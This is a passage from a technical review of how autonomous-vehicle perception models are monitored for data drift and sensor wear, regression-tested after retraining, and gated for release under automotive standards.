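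Few researchers have run such tests. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural architectures cope with change over time, says that earlier work mostly examined static shifts, such as those between domains, and gave little attention to drift that unfolds in real data. The satellite-image experiment by Iovine and colleagues did use real elapsed time, but land use changes more slowly than traffic. The seasonal losses in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* came from changing the scene one factor at a time, so they don't include the effects of the new vehicles, new road layouts and worn sensors that several years on the road would also bring.

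Real road data can change noticeably within weeks. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared road tests from different weeks and found more U-turns on some routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that slowed the test car. Such changes can raise or lower a driving score even if the software stays the same. The paper used data from one week to estimate the scores for two others, and after correcting for the change in conditions, the errors were 0.96% and 0.50%. These results are encouraging for comparing test weeks, but three weeks is too short a period to reveal ageing.

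### Simulated wear

Experiments on sensor ageing mostly imitate its effects. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists causes that engineers know from practice, including ageing electronics and parts loosened by vibration. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* adds fading laser diodes, which shorten the range of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light pulses. The simulations cover much less than these lists. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* represents all degradation of a spacecraft's optics as blur, while acknowledging that the real effects are more diverse.

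*Occluded nuScenes* simulates lens scratches by mixing a scratch texture S into each original image I:

I′(x, y) = (1 − α(x, y)) · I(x, y) + α(x, y) · S(x, y)

where α is the opacity of the scratch at each pixel. This makes for a clean comparison, because the same street appears with and without the scratch and any difference in the detections must come from it. However, α has no connection with age or mileage. A test might show that a certain scratch halves a detector's accuracy without showing whether a lens gets that bad in two years or in twenty.

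*VALISENS* used real lenses on a public road. The camera detector's F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are real, was 0.74 with a clear lens, 0.59 with a broken one and 0.34 with a leaf over part of it. These faults were sudden and known, so the test gives little information about slow wear. F1 also does not distinguish missed objects from false detections. A score of 0.34 could mean that the detector missed almost 80% of objects and raised no false alarms, or that it found every object but almost 80% of its detections were false.

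The more common mAP score has a similar problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that mAP covers a range of confidence thresholds, so it does not show how many objects a detector misses at the threshold used on the road. The same paper notes that the real bad-weather test sets are small, and one of them, Foggy Driving, has 101 images. If a detector succeeds on 90% of 101 independent images, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which could easily hide a modest loss from ageing.

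### Alarms when nothing has changed

The error rates of drift detectors depend heavily on the amount of data. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on census records with 14 features. The detectors were the PSI, the KS test, MMD, a classifier that separates old data from new, and LSDD, which estimates the squared difference between two probability densities. In the first test nothing changed, so every alarm was false. In the second, people's recorded age gradually shifted by between 5 and 20 years over ten days.

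| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, with 50 records a day | False-alarm days in 30, with 200 records a day | Drift days missed, 5-year shift | Drift days missed, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 60% | 16% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 70% | 10% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 92% | 26% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 100% | 54% |

The figures for missed days are for 200 records a day. They include the first days of the drift, when the ages had barely changed, so any detector would realistically have missed at least one day.

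With 50 records, the PSI raised an alarm every day, and chance explains most of this. With ten equal groups and no drift, the PSI averages roughly 9/n for n records. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the alarm level of 0.2, so with 14 features at least one will almost always exceed that level. For 200 records the average is only 0.045. MMD never detected the drift. Singh attributes this to its default kernel settings, which were insensitive to a change in one feature. An image embedding can have hundreds of numbers, so a slight change in a few of them could be missed in the same way.

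Some of Singh's other results are harder to accept. A KS test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even for a single feature, but the reported number never exceeds 0.4. Singh also says the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the results tables show the same counts with and without it for every detector and batch size. The PSI finding is more credible because theory predicts it.

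Singh scored every alarm by whether the data had changed and did not measure whether the model's predictions got worse, so an alarm about a harmless change could count as correct. Many evaluations share this design. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could check a monitor of a model's correctness by testing whether it flags artificially altered data, which is easier than measuring the model's accuracy on all plausible inputs. The runway experiment below shows that this shortcut can be misleading.

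### Monitors for runway detection

A runtime monitor checks, for each image, whether the model's output can be trusted. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a small YOLOv5 network that finds the runway during a landing approach. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the approach cone the system was designed for. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third compares the network's internal values for each detected runway with values recorded for correct detections.

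Dario and colleagues trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, by a strict standard that requires the predicted box to overlap closely with the true one. The paper reports missed failures and wrongly rejected images as shares of all images. The table converts these figures into the share of failures that each monitor missed and the share of correctly predicted images that it rejected.

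| Images | Monitor | Network wrong | Failures missed | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Position and attitude | 20% | 77% | 20% |
| Unaltered | Image statistics | 20% | 80% | 19% |
| Unaltered | Internal values | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| Unaltered | All three | 20% | 52% | 39% |
| Light fog | Image statistics | 24% | 63% | 41% |
| Dense fog | Image statistics | 29% | 4% | 94% |
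| Medium frosted blur | Image statistics | 39% | 85% | 22% |
| Heavy noise | Image statistics | 82% | 0% | 100% |
| Heavy noise | Internal values | 82% | 94% | 46% |

On unaltered images, the three monitors together caught 48% of failures but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught 41% of failures. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% of images without any monitor. The internal-value monitor alone gave a similar error rate among accepted images, 18.1%, while rejecting only 11% of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

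The results in dense fog show that a monitor can detect a change in the images without detecting whether the network is wrong. The image-statistics monitor rejected about 95% of the foggy images, so it would pass the test that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest. But the network was right on 71% of the foggy images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of these too. Rejecting them can be defended, because the operational design domain in this experiment excludes fog, and a pilot might prefer no answer to one from outside the approved conditions. Dario and colleagues also argue that such images are rare. How rare they are depends on the airport, and a monitor that switches the system off in every fog leaves the pilot without it when visibility is worst.

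An alarm based on image statistics can also miss a dangerous fault. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) points out that in driver-assistance cameras, a small artefact can cover a pedestrian while hardly changing the statistics of the whole image. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses large pretrained vision models to recognise unfamiliar scenes, which may help because these models respond to more than brightness or colour. But even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not catch the driving model's errors on familiar ones.

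Monitors that use the network's own internal values can fail along with the network. Under heavy noise, the network was correct on 64% of the images that the internal-value monitor rejected and on only 11% of those it accepted, so acting on the monitor's output did more harm than good. A likely reason is that the monitor checks only runways the network has detected. If the noise hides the runway completely, the monitor has nothing to check and raises no alarm.

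*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a geometric check on a neural network's output. The network predicts where known points of the runway, such as its corners, appear in the image, and how uncertain each prediction is. The system then calculates the camera position and orientation that best fit these points, projects the real runway points back into the image, and rejects the result if they do not match the predictions. This check can catch errors the network makes with high confidence, which its own uncertainty estimates do little to reveal. Satellite-navigation receivers use a similar check to find faulty satellite signals.

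The check also misses some errors. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the camera's position and orientation have six unknowns, so the points can be inconsistent in only two independent ways. If all four corners move sideways together, this looks much like a small turn of the camera, and the check will accept it. More runway points would help detect errors in single points, but not an error that moves all of them consistently.

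Both projects used the LARD runway dataset, which contains synthetic images and real footage. Dario and colleagues excluded the footage from their tests because they had trained the network only on synthetic images. They added fog, blur and noise digitally at three fixed strengths, so the rates in the table apply to sudden degradation. They do not show how early a monitor would react to a lens that clouds over during five years of service.

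### An alarm that needs three votes

Requiring several detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, using four small self-parking vehicles at the University of Stuttgart. Seven software services on a central server coordinate the vehicles, and the researchers recorded each service's processor load and memory use every second.

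The first detector, the Page–Hinkley test, is related to CUSUM and looks for a lasting change in the mean. The second is a KS test between two consecutive time windows, which raises an alarm when the statistic D exceeds 0.15. The third counts measurements that lie unusually far from the reference data when all features are taken together. If three independent detectors each had a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a change, requiring all three to agree would cut false alarms to about 0.01% but reduce detection to 51%. Detectors that use the same data are not independent, so requiring agreement probably reduces both false alarms and detection by less than this.

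Weiß and colleagues installed a real software update on the server after 2,000 seconds, and all three detectors were signalling drift about 600 seconds later. The researchers consider this delay tolerable because the alarm serves only as advice to an operator to retrain the system that looks for faults in the services. That system's F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52 after the update and recovered to 0.65 with retraining, although the researchers used known correct answers in place of a human operator's feedback. Even before the update, the system missed 32% of the injected faults, and 29% of its fault alarms were false.

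The evidence for the drift alarm is much weaker. It comes from one update, and Weiß and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Even if the detectors never agreed in the 33 minutes before the update, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about five false alarms an hour. The reported values are also puzzling. The KS statistic was already 0.1475 before the update, just under its limit. Under the published rule, the third detector should give an alarm only if the share of outliers at least doubles and rises by 0.5. The reported rise from 0.41 to 0.60 meets neither condition, so either the baseline came from a different period or the software used a different rule.

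The researchers also knew exactly when the change happened, which makes it easy to choose reference data from before it. An operator knows the date of an update too, and so hardly needs an alarm for it, but nobody knows when a lens begins to cloud over. This kind of voting might also miss a slow change, since a KS test on consecutive windows compares new data with data that are only slightly older.

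This experiment did not measure how well the vehicles drove. Processor load can double after an update while every vehicle still parks correctly, and an update can make the pedestrian detector worse without changing the load. Such telemetry could help find faults in the server software, but it cannot replace labelled driving data.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

An alarm is more useful if engineers can estimate how much harm the detected change does. If the images from a fleet get darker, for example, the cars may be driving more at night, or new camera firmware may have shortened the exposure. These call for different repairs, because one is a change in the world and the other is a change in how the camera records it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates these two causes and tests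 the effect of each on old data with known labels.

To estimate a model's present performance without new labels, engineers first reproduce the recording fault in the old labelled data, for instance by deleting a field as often as it is now missing in service. They then give more weight to the old records that resemble current ones, comparing them only on features the fault has not affected, and run the model on the result. A second run with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would improve performance.

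How accurately a method estimates a model's performance after drift can depend on what caused the drift. In a test on a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music service, reweighting the old data estimated the F1 score to within 0.01 on average when users really did become less active. When a database failure recorded active users as inactive, the same method was off by 0.16, which was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Another method, which carries old labels over to new records, was off by 0.41 when users became less active and by 0.05 when the database failed.

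Combining the two steps usually worked best. Across twelve public datasets with missing values, the average error of the accuracy estimate was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. For the cancellation model, the error fell from 13.5 points with no correction to 3.0. In a loan-default dataset with missing values, however, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

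Leest and colleagues also followed the cancellation model through twelve simulated weeks that included five faults. Labels arrived only after 37 days. In week 6, one failure affected a large share of the records, but repairing it would have gained very little. In week 12, restoring out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score. An engineer who repaired the largest drift first would have wasted effort. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish the cause. The method assumes that people with similar unaffected features still behave alike, so it would also miss pure concept drift.

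All the faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the researchers assumed that engineers had already identified every one. When the researchers left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified, the estimates got worse. All the data were in tables, where deleting a field reproduces the fault exactly. To use the method on a camera, engineers would have to simulate the effects of a worn lens or new firmware on stored images, and the estimate could be only as accurate as that simulation.

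## Regression testing after a model update

When a programmer corrects a fault in ordinary software, engineers can trace which functions depend on the altered lines and concentrate their tests there, because the rest of the program stays the same. Retraining a neural network usually changes every part of it. Training adjusts the parameters together to reduce the total error over all the examples, and almost any parameter can influence the answer for almost any image. In *Quality Assurance of Predictive Models in Intelligent Systems*, Vrbančič, Lahovnik and Podgorelec quote the phrase "changing anything changes everything", which describes this effect. For example, if a manufacturer adds a thousand images of people on electric scooters to the training data, the new version may also respond differently to a cyclist in fog.

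Retraining a model can change its behaviour even when the training data stay the same. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs, that differed only in their random starting values. Each classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the photographs and correct errors on as many. A good pedestrian detector makes few errors in total, so replacing it with an equally good one would introduce fewer new errors, but nobody could predict which cases they would affect. Engineers therefore have to rerun all the tests after retraining, including those unrelated to what the retraining was meant to improve.

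### Flips gained and lost

Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The positive flip rate (PFR) is the share that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, so

new accuracy − old accuracy = PFR − NFR

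Some researchers divide the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old version got right instead of by all cases, as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) does for language models. The two rates are close if the old version was accurate, but dividing by the cases it got right doubles the rate if it was right only half the time.

In an invented example, engineers run both versions of a pedestrian detector on the same 10,000 scenes.

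| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,400 | 100 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 9,550 | 450 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 95% to 95.5%, with a PFR of 1.5% and an NFR of 1%. McNemar's test shows whether a gain like this could be luck. It uses only the 250 scenes on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each of these scenes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

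(150 − 100)² / (150 + 100) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value this high only about 0.16% of the time, so the new version is better on this mix of scenes.

Yet 80 of the scenes show wet roads at night. The old version got 76 of them right and the new one gets 64, so errors quadrupled from 4 to 16. The new version still scores better overall because wet nights make up only 0.8% of the test set, and its net gain of 62 scenes elsewhere outweighs the net loss of 12. With the same error rates in each condition, the new version would be worse overall for any fleet that does more than 4% of its driving on wet nights.

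A small improvement in accuracy does not mean that little has changed. Since PFR and NFR differ by the gain and add up to the share of cases that flip in either direction,

NFR = (share of cases that flip − gain in accuracy) / 2

For a given amount of change, a smaller gain means more negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found this pattern in updates of language models.

### What a release rule has to contain

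In the release process that Vrbančič and colleagues describe, software evaluates a retrained model on a test set and releases it if it meets set performance criteria. If overall accuracy were the only criterion, the version in the example would go out to every car. The criteria also need to include a list of slices, such as wet roads at night, with a limit for each. Engineers have to choose the slices before the test, because anyone who searches the results afterwards will find some group of scenes on which the new version does worse.

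An ordinary significance test is a poor way to set the limit for a slice. Suppose a slice has 20 scenes, and the update causes three new errors and fixes none, so the number of correct answers drops from 19 to 16. Accuracy has fallen by 15 percentage points, but the p-value is 25%, so the loss is not statistically significant. A rule that blocks an update only when the loss is significant would make release easier for manufacturers who test less.

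Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. Engineers choose a margin δ, the largest loss they would accept, and release the new version only if the data rule out a bigger one. With g scenes gained and l scenes lost among n, the condition at 95% confidence is approximately

(g − l)/n − 1.645 · √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n > −δ

On all 10,000 scenes, the left side is +0.24 percentage points, so the new version passes with any margin. On a slice of 80 scenes with three gained and three lost, it is −5 points. An equally good new version would therefore fail a 2-point margin because the slice is too small. If 7.5% of scenes flip, as they do here, the slice needs about 1,160 scenes to give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing.

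The margin, meaning the largest loss in performance an update is allowed, has to be set by a judgment about safety because statistics cannot determine it. A loss of two points might be tolerable for detecting parked cars at a distance but not for detecting children in the road. Small permitted losses also add up. If each release may be one point worse than the last, ten releases can lose ten points in total without breaking the rule, so the rule should also require comparing each version with a fixed early reference.

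Testing many slices also raises the risk of false alarms. If engineers test 50 independent slices for a significant loss at the 5% level, a new version that is as good as the old one has a 92% chance of failing at least one test. The Bonferroni correction would lower the level for each slice to 0.1%. But if the drop on wet nights came from 14 scenes lost and two gained, its p-value would be about 0.4%, and the corrected test would not flag it.

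Non-inferiority tests don't need this correction if the new version has to pass on every slice. A version that is worse than the margin allows on wet nights has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice, so its chance of passing all 50 is no higher. But a good version could also fail. Even with a 99% chance of passing each slice, it would pass all 50 only about 60% of the time. A manufacturer can improve those odds by collecting more data or choosing fewer slices. Widening the margins would also improve them, but it would weaken the protection.

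### How many scenes are enough

For the most serious errors, engineers may want to see no failures at all. But a test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

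By the rule of three, if a model makes no mistakes on n scenes, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the new version had made no mistakes on the 80 wet-night scenes, its failure rate there could still be as high as 3.7%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, engineers would need 3,000 scenes without a failure, or 150,000 to show it for each of 50 slices. One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

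The rule also applies to negative flips. If none occurred in 10,000 scenes, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, so a fleet that passes a million pedestrians a day could miss up to 300 that the old version would have detected. The trials also have to be independent and typical of conditions in service, so 3,000 frames from one drive are far from enough.

### A release gate from medicine

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) describe a release gate for medical AI that uses both fixed limits and a fixed reference. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from hospital records. A "Golden" set of 4,067 patients is never used for training. The first approved version found 72.3% of the sepsis cases in this set (a sensitivity of 0.723), and this result became the reference for every later version. The gate checks the conditions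 for four outcomes in order and returns the first outcome whose condition is met.

| Outcome | Condition in the sepsis experiment |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the reference |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of 34 monitored features have drifted, or there are concerns about fairness or explainability |
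| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on new patients or if more than 90% of the features have drifted. A new version can therefore pass the gate while the alarm is sounding for the old one.

The researchers retrained the model ten times and disturbed the data in some of the later rounds. When they mixed in data from patients at a second hospital, the gate gave conditional approval. In the next round, sensitivity was 0.702, well above the fixed limits but 0.021 below the reference, so the version went to clinical review. After they corrupted most of the labels for sepsis cases in a large batch of data, sensitivity fell to 0.428 and the gate rejected the version.

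One decision contradicts the published rule. In the round after the clinical review, sensitivity fell further, to 0.697, which is 0.026 below the reference. The gate still approved the version, and Afdideh and colleagues say it passed all the checks. Either the software applied a different rule or the published conditions are incomplete.

The gate also approved a version whose specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly cleared, had dropped from 0.933 to 0.856, more than doubling false alarms among these patients. The rule compares only sensitivity with the reference and requires specificity only to stay above 0.60. A pedestrian-detection gate with the same kind of rule could release a version that brakes twice as often for pedestrians who aren't there.

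The tolerance of 0.015 is also too fine for the data. The Golden set contains about 360 sepsis cases if sepsis is as common there as in the first training set, so the tolerance amounts to about five patients. Afdideh and colleagues compare the raw figures without confidence limits because they consider 4,067 patients a large sample. They recommend non-inferiority tests for samples below about 500, but sensitivity is calculated from only the roughly 360 sepsis cases.

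A second experiment, on brain-tumour scans, better supports comparing each version with earlier ones. The gate required each version to do at least as well as the last approved one on 200 scans taken after treatment. After the researchers added a first batch of pre-surgery scans to the training data, the score for overlap with the true tumour outline was 0.742. As they added the rest, it fell to 0.698. All of these versions would have passed the fixed limit of 0.676, but the gate rejected every one after the peak. Scores on pre-surgery scans mostly rose over the same period. A car manufacturer could face the same trade-off if adding training data from a second city makes its detector worse in the first.

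### Training a new version to keep old answers

Manufacturers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues use a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Plain distillation would also pass on the old network's mistakes. Their version, focal distillation, gives extra weight to the examples that the old network got right:

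loss = classification loss + λ · Σ_i [α + β · (1 if the old network was right on image i, otherwise 0)] · D_i

where D_i is the distance between the two networks' outputs for image i, and λ, α and β set how strongly the new network has to imitate the old one. On the ImageNet photographs, this cut the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35%. Total error stayed about the same, at 30.5% compared with 30.3% for ordinary training. Both networks had the same design and training data, however, so the experiment did not show whether the method can preserve old answers while the model improves.

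Averaging the outputs of several networks, for both the old and the new version, reduced the NFR further, to 1.70%. Each ensemble had 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for a single network, and would be a heavy load for a car's computer.

Adding new categories causes further flips because the new categories compete with the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant to the scores of the new categories during training and removes it afterwards. This raises the new categories' scores during training, so the network has to learn clearer distinctions for the old ones. To protect accuracy on the new categories, the network is also trained to imitate a second network, trained separately on all the categories. On ImageNet, the NFR for the old categories fell from 9.15% to 6.02%, but total error rose from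 32.9% to 34.1%. A variant avoided this increase, with an NFR of 6.09% and a total error of 32.8%. Even so, about one in 16 photographs from the old categories went from correct to wrong after the update.

Other methods combine the old and new models more directly. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds that retraining on an enlarged dataset produces many negative flips, and proposes setting the parameters between those of the old and new models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that run both models and choose between their answers case by case. A car using such a method would need enough computing power for both models and a reliable way to decide which one to trust.

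A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to which cases will flip. *ELODI* (2022) reports that negative flips include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, as well as borderline cases. Some regressions don't appear on ordinary test images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an updated model can misclassify some slightly altered inputs that the old version classified correctly. A reference set should therefore include altered copies of its images.

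An update can also cause false alarms in the drift detectors described earlier. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes a new model that keeps the old one's correct decisions from one whose internal representations remain comparable with the old ones. A new model may meet only the first condition, and a detector that compares live embeddings with stored ones would then raise an alarm on the day of the update, even if the streets looked the same as before. Engineers can avoid this by recomputing the reference embeddings with the new version.

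Most of this evidence comes from photographs with one label each or from language models. The results are also averages, so a method that prevents 60% of all negative flips could prevent none of those on wet nights. Each slice therefore still needs its own limit.

### Stored images, fresh images and replayed drives

Engineers usually start a release by running the old and new versions of the model on the same frozen set of reference images. They can then find every output that changed and look at the scene that caused it. This does not test how the new version handles anything that appeared after the images were collected, such as a new type of scooter.

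The set also loses value each time engineers use it to choose between models. Suppose they try 20 equally good candidates on 10,000 scenes, and any two candidates differ in correctness on 2.5% of the scenes. By luck alone, the highest-scoring candidate will seem about 0.2 points better than it is, compared with a gain of 0.5 points in the example above. Over many releases, engineers also tend to collect training data that resemble the scenes the model keeps failing, so it improves more on the test than on the road. Engineers can slow this process by keeping a second set that they use only for the final release decision. When they replace a set, they can run the old version of the model on the new scenes too, so they can still compare it with the new version.

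Data from recent drives cover what the frozen test set misses. The old and updated models have to run on the same drives because road conditions vary from week to week. Recent data also have gaps, such as the absence of snow in drives from July, and people have to label the images before the release date.

In log replay, engineers run the new software on recorded sensor data from whole drives, in the original order. This can reveal faults that single images do not, such as a detector losing a pedestrian for half a second behind a lamp post. Replay works well for software whose inputs do not depend on its earlier outputs. It can also work when the same inputs should still produce the same result after an update. For example, *ARIA* (2026), a test system for car infotainment screens, repeats recorded actions on a new software version and flags any difference in the final state.

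Replaying a recorded drive can test what an updated model detects and show where it first makes a different decision from the old version. It cannot show what would have happened next, because the recording does not change when the car's behaviour does. If the new version brakes at 3 m/s² where the old one kept its speed, the car would be six metres further back after two seconds, but the recorded images still come from the old position. A driver behind would have braked or swerved, but in the recording that driver passes through the place where the car should now be.

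### Simulation and the choice of scenarios

Closed-loop simulation computes the consequences of the new version's decisions. The simulator moves the car accordingly, lets the other road users react, and produces the next sensor data from the new position. Its results depend on how accurately it models people and sensors. If simulated drivers always leave room for a merging car, a version that merges too aggressively will pass. The simulator also contains only the situations someone has thought to include.

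Simulation is slow, so testers may want to rerun only some of the scenarios. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing them, using seven simulated vehicles, 22 driving scenarios and two functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Before any update, all 224 tests passed, and the researchers recorded how close each had come to failing, for instance how close the car came to the 20-metre minimum distance from the car in front. After an update, they first reran the tests that had come closest to failing.

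Across five updates, running the tests in order of margin reached a failing test after three tests on average, compared with 5.3 in random order. An existing method, which starts with the tests that had abrupt jumps in their signals, needed only 1.6, but ordering by margin found more of the failures early overall. For one update, which reduced both the following distance and the maximum braking, ordering by margin was worse than random order at finding the first failure.

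Bombarda and colleagues also tried skipping tests. If all seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, they tested only the one with the smallest margin and applied its result to the others. At the most aggressive setting, this missed no failures for one update but 17 of 25 (68%) for another, which had shortened how far ahead the lane-keeping controller planned. Some of the remaining tests still failed, so engineers would have known that something was wrong. The time saved is unclear because the paper gives 59 hours for all 224 tests, but only about 24.5 hours for the two groups that make them up.

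These results probably don't carry over to retrained networks. The updates changed controller settings, in one case limiting the brakes to 10% of their force, and between 8% and 36% of the relevant tests then failed. A retrained detector might fail in only one scenario, and random order would then need 112 of the 224 tests on average to find it. Ordering by margin would find it sooner only if that scenario had already been close to failing. Bombarda and colleagues say that their method works best when the earlier margins relate to behaviour in the same way after the update. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, and the high-confidence flips in *ELODI* suggest that a model can fail a scenario it previously passed by a wide margin. Running the riskiest scenarios first has no drawback as long as the others follow, but skipping scenarios is hard to justify for a retrained model.

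Engineers should test every new version of a model on known failures, such as a collision with a van blocking the car's lane. But a new version could pass the original scene and still fail when the van is two metres further on. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate families of such variants. A language model proposes changes to the weather, the route or other road users, fixed rules turn these changes into simulator scenarios, and people check whether the new failure has the same cause as the original. They need to check because a car can fail in a variant for an unrelated reason. In one case, a variant of a collision led to a car running a red light instead.

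The method raised the share of variants that strictly preserved the cause of the original failure by 6.7 percentage points compared with asking a language model for scenarios directly, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the increase was 10.6 points and significant (p = 0.011). These figures measure how well the variants match the original failure, not how many regressions they would catch in a later version.

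### Real hardware and real roads

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the car's actual computer to a simulator that sends it artificial sensor signals in real time. This can reveal problems that don't appear on a powerful office computer, such as rounding errors or late outputs. If the new version takes a tenth of a second longer to detect an obstacle, a car at 108 km/h travels three metres further before it reacts. But because the sensor signals are artificial, engineers learn little about the effects of a dirty or worn lens. Simulating an hour of driving also takes an hour on each test rig, which limits the number of scenarios they can test.

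In shadow mode, the new version runs in customers' or test cars alongside the old version and receives the same sensor data, but only the old version or the driver controls the car. The images from the road have no labels. Every flip, positive or negative, is a case where the two versions disagree, so people need to label only the disagreements to compare the versions' accuracy. If the versions in the example above only had to classify whether a scene contained a pedestrian, people would need to label 250 scenes instead of 10,000.

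Comparing versions, like comparing sensors, does not reveal errors they share. Shadow mode also has the same basic weakness as log replay, because the new version receives images from positions that the old version or the driver chose. If the new version would have pulled out to overtake, the test does not show how the manoeuvre would have ended.

The new version controls cars on public roads only once it is released. In a staged release, the manufacturer first updates a small part of the fleet, after getting any legal approval it needs, and waits before updating the rest. This limits how many cars a bad version can affect, but the early stages provide little evidence about rare events. If 1,000 cars drive 40 km a day for a week without a crash, the rule of three implies that the crash rate could still be as high as one per 93,000 km, or one every six years for a driver who covers 15,000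 km a year. The first cars may also not be typical of the fleet. If they all drive in a dry city, or during the school holidays, the manufacturer could miss a regression on wet nights or one like Waymo's with school buses.

If an update goes wrong, the manufacturer can roll the fleet back to the previous version. A rollback is also an update, so engineers have to test it in advance, including whether the old model still works with any camera firmware or maps that changed in the meantime. Cars without a connection keep the faulty version until they can download the old one, so the manufacturer may also need a way to switch the function off. Vrbančič and colleagues list rollback among the common automatic responses to data drift, but it is poorly suited to drift because, if the streets have changed, the older model will usually fit them even less well than the one it replaces.

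## What road vehicle rules require after deployment

Some rules on software in service are law, and a manufacturer that breaks them can lose the approval it needs to sell a type of vehicle. Others are voluntary standards, which engineers use to produce the evidence authorities want.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Evidence of continued performance | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
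| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Analyses and tests of faults and of weak performance | The manufacturer or an assessor it hires, with no legal deadline |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | An argument for the safety of the AI, re-evaluated during operation | The manufacturer or an assessor it hires, with no legal deadline |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where countries apply it, as EU members and Japan do | A record of each update and its effect on approved systems | An approval authority, which audits the process at least every three years and can ask for the records |
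| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | A safety management system, a safety case and reports from vehicles in service | An approval authority, before approval and through reports afterwards |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Binding on manufacturers only where a country puts it into national law | The same main elements as Regulation 185 | Depends on national law |

### The voluntary standards

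ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. In a stop-sign detector, a malfunction could be a memory fault that corrupts a parameter or a programming error that swaps the images from two cameras. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the car is exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. Higher ratings call for stricter measures.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a detector that misses signs in fog. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these failures, then improve the function or restrict where it may operate.

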